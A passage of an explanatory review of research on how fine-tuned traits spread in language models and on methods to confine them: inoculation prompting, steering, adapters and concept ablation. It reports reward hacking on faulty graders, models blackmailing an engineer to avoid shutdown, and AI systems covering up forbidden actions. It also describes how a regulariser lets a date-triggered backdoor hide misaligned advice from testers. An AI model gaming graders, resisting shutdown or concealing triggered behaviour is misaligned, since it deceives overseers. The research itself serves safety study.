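If the intercepts are equal, the lines cross at a medical rate of 50%, and below that point late-layer training spreads the behaviour more. A shallow slope therefore doesn't guarantee less spread, and we need to compare actual models that learned the behaviour equally well.

Mukherjee and colleagues paired early-layer and late-layer runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. Over 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer runs had a median out-of-domain rate only 2 points lower. But in the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe in-domain answers at least half the time, the median difference was 28 points, and the late-layer model had the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of them. The real data thus resemble the last column of the table more than the middle one. Late-layer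 training helps most when the model has learned the behaviour thoroughly, so it suits a developer who wants the behaviour in one domain only, but does little for one who is worried about a small amount of bad data.

The depth effect was consistent for unsafe advice. The late-layer slope was lower in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was a median of 0.28 below the slope for full fine-tuning, a much larger change than weight decay or LoRA produced. Training only early layers sometimes made the behaviour spread more than full fine-tuning did. When OLMo was trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for early layers, 0.82 for the full model and 0.69 for late layers.

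Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common in other subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that the model treats the new subjects as if they were in-domain. That may be because the examples share a form as well as a trait. In each one, a user introduces himself, states a false belief and gets agreement, whether the subject is law or finance.

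A further experiment suggests that late-layer training also limits the spread of useful abilities. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages, scoring its answers against reference answers instead of using a judge. Training late layers again gave shallower slopes. The biology tutor's makers want knowledge from medical text to carry over to plants, and late-layer training might reduce that transfer as well as the unwanted spread.

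Nobody knows why depth matters. One guess is that late layers come after the layers where the model represents an unsafe character. To test a similar idea, the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the activations of an untrained copy of Qwen, one layer at a time. This produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. How easily a behaviour can be switched on at a layer evidently doesn't determine how far it spreads when the model is trained at that layer.

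### From one context to another

The goblin habit spread in a different way. The questions that users asked could be the same, and only the system prompt differed. Zhao and colleagues, whose work on goblins and other planted habits came up earlier, measure this kind of spread with a quantity they call narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The narrowness of a trained behaviour is how often it appears under the persona used in training minus how often it appears under other prompts, leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for it. In one set of runs, models trained to mention goblins under a distinctive persona mentioned them in 63.8% of answers under that persona and 0.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of about 63 percentage points. Sycophancy trained in the same way appeared in 67.1% of answers under the persona and 46.1% under other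 prompts, a narrowness of 21 points.

Narrowness is easy to compute, but unlike the probit line, it doesn't distinguish a model that learned almost nothing from one that misbehaves everywhere. Narrowness is close to zero in both cases because the rate of misbehaviour barely changes between prompts. A low value means broad spread only when the rate under the training prompt is high.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to predict narrowness before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model under each system prompt and averaged the internal activations at the last token of the input. They then measured how much the direction of this average differed from its direction with no added system prompt. Across their 120 fine-tuned models, larger differences correlated with greater narrowness, as reported earlier (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B).

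A correlation of that size leaves about half the variation unexplained. When the researchers compared only the order of the prompts, the correlation was lower, at 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend using distance to judge which of several training prompts will confine a behaviour best, but warn against using it to estimate how far the behaviour will spread.

According to the Persona Hierarchy Model, a language model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour appears everywhere, whereas training under a remote prompt mostly changes a local persona.

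A small experiment illustrates the default persona's reach. Training Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. The trained model still accepted 26.2% of such requests when a system prompt told it to refuse them. The original model still refused about a quarter of the harmful requests when a prompt told it to accept everything.

The researchers replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model. Replacing activations at the system prompt tended to remove more of the behaviour when it was narrow. Broad behaviours depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. These results fit the theory, but the researchers ran this test on only two of the four behaviours.

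### Changing the spread by training in two stages

If closeness to the default persona causes broad spread, then after a prompt is moved closer to it, what a model next learns under that prompt should spread more broadly. The two-stage experiment described earlier, which first matched a playful prompt to the default, supports this. The same step reduced the narrowness of cheating on programming tests from 18.5 points to −0.1, and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a "competitor" prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour.

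As a control, they made two unrelated personas resemble each other. This left the playful prompt about as far from the default as before, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9, so some of the broadening comes from additional training of any sort. Distance probably also has its own effect, because matching the playful prompt to the default had lowered narrowness further, to 5.6.

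Ordinary training history can have a similar effect. After a first stage that taught the model to mention goblins without a system prompt, a second stage under a distinctive persona led it to mention them almost everywhere, and narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the first stage alone had already put goblins into 46% of answers under other prompts. Stronger evidence is that training on goblins first also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy, from 20.7 to 7.4. Companies often fine-tune models that others have already trained in several stages, and those earlier stages may affect how far the companies' changes spread.

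### Keeping the default persona fixed

The same theory suggests how to confine a behaviour: train it under one prompt while holding the model's default behaviour in place. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularisation. In its basic form, the training minimises

loss on the training examples + KL(original model ‖ model in training)

The KL term has the same form as the penalty described earlier, but it compares the two models' answers under the default prompt rather than the training prompt. It therefore penalises changes to the model's default behaviour but not the changes the developer wants under the training prompt.

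The researchers tried it on a difficult case, the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", under which behaviours had spread widely. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Model and behaviour | No penalty, training prompt | No penalty, other prompts | With penalty, training prompt | With penalty, other prompts |
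|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |

The penalty applied under only one prompt, but it reduced the behaviour under many others not used in training. It had little effect under the training prompt. In Llama, however, reward hacking still appeared in about a quarter of answers under other prompts, so it was not fully confined to the training prompt.

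This tool could also help someone hide misbehaviour from testers. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with a trigger in the system prompt, such as the date 4 July 2031. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.8% of the time when the trigger was present and 40.3% when it was absent. With the penalty, the rates were 59.5% and 2.1%.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty largely prevented the behaviour instead of only confining it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42–55% of answers across four system prompts, and the rate was 53.6% even under a prompt that forbade it. With persona-preserving regularisation, the rate was at most 0.2% under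 all four prompts, including the one used in training. Some hacking remained under a fifth prompt that explained the loophole and invited the model to use it.

The two settings plausibly differ because fine-tuning examples show the model exactly what to do, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must stumble on an exploit before the reward can reinforce it, and a penalty on unusual behaviour makes that less likely. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the hacking but preserved less of the accuracy gain from training. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.4% without any penalty, to 44.2% with the persona-preserving penalty and to 40.7% with the ordinary one. These are averages of three runs each and vary by several points, so the accuracy ranking is less certain than the fall in hacking.

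In all these experiments, the context is a fixed system prompt. In real use, it may build up over a long conversation or come from a document the user pastes in, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default predicts anything in those cases.

### Making good behaviour spread

Developers who train a model to be honest or to accept human oversight have the opposite problem, because they want the behaviour to carry over to situations unlike any in the training examples. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, and some, including its own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

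They argue that the model misbehaved because the good behaviour it learned in safety training didn't spread to the dilemmas. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model worked on its own and used software tools. With little relevant training, they think, the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about treacherous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the persona research well, since it suggests that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of one character.

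Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. In each transcript, an assistant could cheat or sabotage to further its goal but doesn't. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour across the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and reject deception, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

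Three million tokens of a very different dataset matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

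The model trained on advice and the model trained on test-like dilemmas scored nearly the same on the blackmail test, but they differed on an automated audit that covered many other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall, whereas training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audit measures. The test-like training also made the blackmail test less useful, because a good score was no longer strong evidence of how the model behaved in general.

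Kutasov and colleagues got further improvements from text without demonstrations. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, none of them aimed at the blackmail scenario. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

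Documents of this kind can also change what a model learns from later training data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on texts about different specifications could end up with different values. The fine-tuning data fit several sets of values (an example of underspecification), and the earlier training influenced which set the model adopted.

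Kutasov and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized Claude models, and they don't claim to know why the documents and stories work. Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey introduces the team's new priorities by describing recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and people or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

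Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with long conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

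These findings are compatible with Lindsey's assessment. Each of the ten problems had public benchmarks, so the agents could try one method after another and keep what worked. A developer who wants to give a model a good character has no comparable score to improve, and the situations that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to test.

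## Learning a wanted trait without an unwanted one from the same examples

Suppose the biology tutor's makers obtain 20,000 transcripts of lessons by an excellent teacher who calls every student's answer brilliant, even when it is wrong. A model fine-tuned on these transcripts will probably learn both to teach well and to flatter. The company can't filter out the flattering replies without also losing the good teaching in them. It could pay someone to rewrite every reply, but that is expensive and fixes only the faults that somebody has noticed.

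The company needs selective generalisation, in which a model learns and generalises a wanted trait but not an unwanted one in the same data. Its tutor should explain photosynthesis as well as the teacher explains kidneys, but without flattering anyone. Researchers have tried several training methods that don't change the answers in the data. Most of these rely on inoculation, which means supplying the unwanted trait from outside during training so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

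### How a useless method can pass the test

A test of selective generalisation can mislead if researchers measure only the unwanted trait, because any method that stops a model from learning then looks like a success. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives setting the step size to zero as the simplest example. A tutor trained this way learns neither the unwanted flattery nor the wanted biology.

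Riché and colleagues also describe a subtler problem in much of the research on emergent misalignment. Researchers often treat a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, as the trait to learn, and broad misalignment as the trait to avoid. A method that stops all generalisation then scores perfectly, because the model gives bad medical advice as taught but does not become misaligned more broadly. They argue that developers rarely want to stop all generalisation. They therefore pair two traits that both spread, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice, and check whether a method lets one spread while blocking the other.

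Persona-preserving regularisation would suit developers who want to stop the spread altogether, such as a company that wants jokes under one system prompt and nowhere else. But the tutor's makers need good teaching to carry over to topics that aren't in the transcripts, so a method that blocks all spread would defeat their purpose.

### Asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt

In October 2025 two groups independently published a method called inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait. The tutor's makers might add "You praise every idea a student has, even a wrong one." They leave the answers unchanged, train as usual, and remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

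Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.02 to the word "Brilliant" at the start of an answer. The loss on that word is −ln 0.02, about 3.9, and training will change the weights to make flattery more likely. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.8, the loss is only about 0.2, and the model has little left to learn from that word. The instruction doesn't help the model predict the explanation of kidneys that follows, so the model still has to learn to write it.

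Tan and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed both traits, even on unrelated prompts. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset led the model to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, but adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples made it reliably answer in French.

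They also tried "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained examples of cheating on tests, and one contained only strange tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour when tested without it. These results are less informative than the ones with Spanish and capitals because the surviving trait was narrow, so a method that blocked all generalisation could also have produced them.

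The same account would explain why the "educational-insecure" dataset causes so little misalignment, since the user's request for flawed code works like an inoculation prompt.

The meaning of the instruction matters. One prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" was then about as effective as an explicit instruction at keeping the model from learning to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals. A prompt can apparently work through what the model already associates with it, though not reliably.

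In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at whether useful abilities survive. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They tried four instructions to cheat in this way, and with two of them the fine-tuned model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning. They think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples.

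In another test, they trained a model to rate restaurant reviews using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and all the others were neutral or negative. They then reversed the pattern in the test data. Ordinary training on these data made the model less accurate. Training with the best instruction, which told the model to rely on the pattern, restored most of the lost accuracy. They also reduced sycophancy in a small model trained on mathematics, and toxicity in a model trained on rude but persuasive Reddit replies.

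### What a prompt cannot do

Developers can choose an inoculation prompt by checking how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted trait before training. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to work better, with correlation coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case fits the theory less well, because some prompts inoculated the Qwen base model well even though none made it cheat before fine-tuning. The model may have learned to follow the instruction during fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

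Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" a student's solution was correct reduced its sycophancy, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Early experiments suggested that longer training may weaken the protection. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to. The trait may still appear when prompts resemble the training instruction, as Dubiński and colleagues found for emergent misalignment.

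Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish reduced how much the model learned to write in capitals. One reason, according to Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), is that a fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing.

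In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute this problem to underspecification. If every training prompt asks for flattery, no example shows whether the model should also teach well when nobody asks for flattery. They set aside examples without the unwanted trait, equal to 5% of the dataset, and repeated them until they made up 25% of the training examples. These examples had varied prompts that did not ask for the trait, while the rest kept the inoculation prompt.

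Across five pairs of traits, with three training runs for each, the models kept more of the wanted trait than models trained with ordinary inoculation. They also showed the unwanted trait under other prompts about as rarely as models trained on clean data. The unwanted trait came back when the researchers put contaminated examples in the clean group, but inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. Based on these figures, the tutor's makers would need about 1,000 transcripts without flattery, and they should inoculate any transcript they are unsure about.

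### Inoculation in production training

Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning because the model trains on answers it writes itself. An instruction that asks for cheating makes the model cheat more often, so the reward reinforces more cheating. Inoculation can still be worthwhile if the cheating does less damage than what the model would otherwise learn from it.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in the company's production programming environments and then became broadly misaligned. When they changed the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but emergent misalignment fell by 75–90%, according to Riché and colleagues' summary of the results. The educational dataset had a similar effect.

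Outside researchers have not clearly reproduced this benefit. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, with a different instruction about cheating each time. The model learned to cheat in every run, and did so soonest when the prompt asked it to. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on two tests, which measure whether a model disrupts a monitor or frames a colleague.

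That is only weak evidence against the method. Each instruction had a single run, with a KL penalty that may have limited misalignment. Cheating also led to misalignment much less consistently in the open models than in Anthropic's, so inoculation had less to prevent.

A variant called recontextualisation is meant to avoid the extra cheating. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, and developers then train it on those answers under a prompt that encourages cheating. Gradient routing is an alternative that doesn't use such prompts. It confines what the model learns from suspect examples to weights that developers can remove.

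### Adding the trait to the activations

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the unwanted trait as a list of numbers instead of an instruction. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how it works. The developer collects answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, and runs the model on both. At each layer the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Averaging the activations for each set of answers and subtracting one average from the other gives a persona vector:

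v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector to the activations h at one layer, for every token:

new h = h + εv

The number ε sets the strength of the vector. Adding the vector makes the model tend to show the trait before training starts, so the weights don't have to move in that direction to fit the data. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

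Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on answers that were malicious and entirely in capitals, so a selective method should let it learn the capitals but not the malice. They scored malice, which they call "evil", from 0 to 100. For a fair comparison, they chose strengths at which the two methods left about the same amount of capitalisation.

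| Training | Evil score | Capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation, with a prompt drawn from a set of three | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering, ε = 2 | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Both methods removed most of the malice, but also nearly half of a harmless trait, the use of capitals. Stronger versions of each method removed almost all of the malice, but also most of the capitals.

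The methods differed more when the model already had the trait. Grant and colleagues trained an already malicious model further on malicious data. Steering left its score 61 points lower than training without a defence did, whereas inoculation made a difference of only 0.7 points. Inoculation worked somewhat better with one fixed prompt instead of three, but steering still lowered the score far more.

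To find out why, they measured whether the first training steps push the activations towards the evil vector or away from it, using a cosine that is positive when the push is towards it. The cosine was 0.012 with no defence, 0.002 with inoculation prompts and −0.021 with steering. The prompts almost cancelled the push towards the evil vector, and steering reversed it.

Inoculation prompts and steering also affected the loss differently. The prompts reduced the average loss on the malicious text from 3.70 to 3.36, as we would expect if they made the text less surprising. Steering raised the loss to 3.97 at ε = 2 and lowered it only when ε was 1 or less, though the protection kept improving at higher strengths. At those strengths the vector adds more malice than is needed to fit the data, so the loss falls if the weights change to counteract the vector. That change remains after the developer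 removes the vector, which would explain how steering can remove a trait the model already had.

Grant and colleagues changed the direction in which training pushes the model and confirmed that it matters. When they forced training to push away from the evil vector, the evil score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they only removed the push along that vector, the score was still 89.6. The model evidently has other ways to learn malice, so the vector does not capture everything about the trait.

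Steering can fail when its vector doesn't capture the trait. In the same Qwen model, steering with a vector for hallucination (making things up) only reduced the trait's score from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

A vector can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a hallucination vector while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on made-up answers. At the highest strength, the model still scored 77% on hallucination, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. This drop is welcome, and much of it may come from undoing damage the fine-tuning had done to the model's refusals. But with a sycophancy vector, the same rate in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a standard test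 of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so developers who check only for lost knowledge would miss such effects. Each result comes from a single run.

### Adding the trait as a removable adapter

A prompt can supply only a trait that the model is able and willing to show when asked. Riché and colleagues avoid this limit by training the trait into a LoRA adapter, in three steps:

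1. They train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a new task adapter on the data that contain both traits.
3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

In the tutor example, the inoculation adapter might learn flattery from ordinary conversations unrelated to biology. With that adapter attached, the model already flatters, so the task adapter can lower the loss mainly by learning to teach. Attaching the inoculation adapter reduced the loss at the start of training in most of the settings Riché and colleagues tried.

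The examples for the first step needn't resemble the main training data. Adapters trained on unrelated conversations suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as adapters trained on matching prompts. But the adapter's content matters. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. One that carried an unrelated trait slightly weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model learned to show both traits only when that adapter was present.

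The plain method also weakens the wanted trait. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a research summary with a discussion below it, attributes this to the model learning the wanted trait as something that accompanies the unwanted one. For example, a tutor model that has always flattered while teaching may teach less well once the flattery is gone.

Gated inoculation adapters address this by letting the model turn the inoculation down where it isn't needed. A LoRA adapter first compresses the activation x into a short list of numbers, Ax, and then expands that list into a change to the model's activations. The gated version multiplies each number in the list by a gate between 0 and 1:

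g = σ(Wx + b)

change = B(g ⊙ Ax)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. All gates start at 0.5, and training adjusts W and b while A and B stay frozen. The gates learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they settle before the adapter has learned much. In the tutor example, they might stay open while the model greets the student and close when it starts to explain kidneys.

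Complementary gates also control the task adapter:

change = B₁(g ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g) ⊙ A₂x)

The numbers 1 and 2 mark the inoculation adapter and the task adapter, respectively. If a gate is at 0.9, the corresponding part of the inoculation adapter works at 90% strength and the matching part of the task adapter at 10%. The task adapter then has little influence on the flattering words and learns little from them. Developers discard the gates along with the inoculation adapter.

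Someone in the discussion suggested the simpler change of letting the inoculation adapter keep learning slowly during the main training. The adapter's developer had tried this in one setting and remembered that it did little to help suppress the unwanted trait and significantly reduced the wanted one.

### Removing the concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Helena Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, prevents a model from using the concept behind an unwanted trait during training, whereas inoculation supplies the trait. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and look for the main directions in which its activations have changed. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate each direction most and picks out the directions that represent something unwanted. In a model trained on insecure code, some directions responded to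 text about crime, violence or secrets.

The researchers then repeat the fine-tuning and project these directions out of the activations:

new h = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept. If the activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the projection leaves (0, 4). Later layers receive no information along the unwanted direction in the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions. No training signal travels back along that direction to earlier layers in the backward pass, when the software computes gradients. The model therefore has to fit the data in some other way. The developers remove the projection at deployment.

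*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. With one way of finding the directions, CAFT reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model. To rule out that CAFT merely slows learning, the researchers also trained models without it on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than models that wrote equally insecure code.

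They also tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading pattern fitted every training example. In one, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to answer. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes scored near 0%, and CAFT raised accuracy to nearly 100%. These tests are stronger evidence of selectivity than the insecure-code experiment, because the wanted skill had to carry over to new data.

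CAFT depends on finding the right directions, which can take a lot of manual work. It failed on a task that required separating questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate such closely related concepts. Even with the right directions, the model may still represent the concept in other ways or learn a different unwanted trait that nobody thought to remove.

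### Penalising change on neutral data

Unlike every method so far, a KL penalty on neutral data does not require the developer to know what the unwanted trait is. The developer adds a KL term to the loss, much as in persona-preserving regularisation, but computes it on ordinary prompts and answers that show neither trait. The penalty is large if the tutor starts to praise questions about train tickets, but training on the transcripts can still change how it teaches biology. The penalty is used only during training, so the developer has nothing to remove at deployment.

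The weakness is that the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If the developer wants the model to answer everything in French, French answers to neutral questions raise the penalty just as harmful answers do, so a heavier penalty suppresses both.

### Nine tests of all five methods

Riché and colleagues compared the five methods, including all three kinds of inoculation adapter, on nine combinations of model and traits. "Misalignment" in the table means broad misalignment caused by harmful advice on the subject in brackets.

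| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment (medicine) |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical vocabulary | Misalignment (finance) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | All capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment (extreme sports) |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment (extreme sports) |
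| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B base | All capitals | Sycophancy |

They put the results on a common scale, where 0 is the level of each trait before fine-tuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on clean data. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after ordinary training on the contaminated data. Suppose a model never answers in French before fine-tuning, but does so 95% of the time after clean training and 76% of the time with some method. The method's wanted score is 76/95, or 0.8. If harmful answers rise from 1% to 41% with ordinary training but only to 9% with the method, its unwanted score is (9 − 1)/(41 − 1), or 0.2.

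The difference between the two scores, here 0.6, measures selectivity. It is 0 both for a model that learned neither trait (0 − 0) and for one that fully learned both (1 − 1), so a method cannot raise it just by stopping the model from learning.

#### French without the harmful advice

In one of the two extreme sports settings, Riché and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate a dataset of dangerous sports advice into French. They also made a harmless French version to see what ideal training data would achieve. To train the inoculation adapter, they took 5,000 general conversations and had another model rewrite the answers to be blatantly misaligned. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with each method and asked it 48 questions unrelated to sport, ten times each.

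The plain and gated adapters reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and preserved about as much of the model's French. The version with complementary gates performed about as well as prompting. All these methods could be selective here because both traits appear in answers to the unrelated questions.

#### French without the cipher

The cipher setting tests whether a method can block a new capability. The cipher moves the first letter of each word forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8, and so on, wrapping from "z" to "a", so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". Riché and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 French answers encoded this way. They wanted it to learn to answer in French but not to write in the cipher, although the training answers contained no ordinary French.

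An inoculation prompt can explain the cipher, but the model can't follow the explanation, so the prompt doesn't make the encoded text less surprising. Inoculation prompting therefore failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With all three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. However, the model was weak at using the cipher even after ordinary training. Its decoded French scored a little over 0.20 for quality with 50,000 examples and almost zero with 5,000, so blocking a capability that a model learns well could be harder.

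Two other settings were also difficult for prompting. Qwen2.5-7B refuses to write hate speech when asked, and prompting failed to suppress this trait, while the adapters succeeded. The Gemma base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and only the adapters suppressed even part of its sycophancy. Preventative steering did well in two of the three difficult settings.

#### The average result

Averaged over all nine settings, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most, but it kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. With complementary gates, the model kept about as much of the wanted trait as with ordinary training and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as with steering. CAFT and the KL penalty did worse than the best trade-offs between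 keeping one trait and suppressing the other, and the KL penalty came last even though the researchers chose its best strength separately for each setting.

These rankings are uncertain because the methods' results varied greatly between settings, and the 95% confidence intervals for the averages are too wide to tell how much better the adapters are than prompting or steering. The choice of settings also put prompting at a disadvantage, since Riché and colleagues designed three of the nine to be difficult for it. On the other hand, in the four settings with misalignment, they used the best of three attempts at prompting and steering but the first adapter they trained.

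CAFT's low ranking deserves particular caution, because a different way of finding its directions might have given a different result. The researchers found them with the help of the inoculation adapter, whereas Casademunt and colleagues had used a model fine-tuned on the task. The change made sense because a model fine-tuned on both traits would mix them up. The KL penalty's poor performance is easier to trust, because both of the paired traits spread and the penalty resists both.

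A developer who mainly wants to avoid the unwanted trait would probably choose the plain adapter, and one who must keep the wanted trait would choose complementary gates. Neither could know before training how well the choice would work for their data, because no one has found a way to predict the best method.

#### Prompts that bring the trait back

Riché and colleagues also counted unexpected triggers, which are prompts that bring out the unwanted trait without asking for it. They tested four kinds. For a training instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the first kind negated the instruction ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant") and the second copied its form ("You are a curious, playful assistant"). The third used one of its keywords in a harmless sentence, and the fourth mentioned the subject of the training data.

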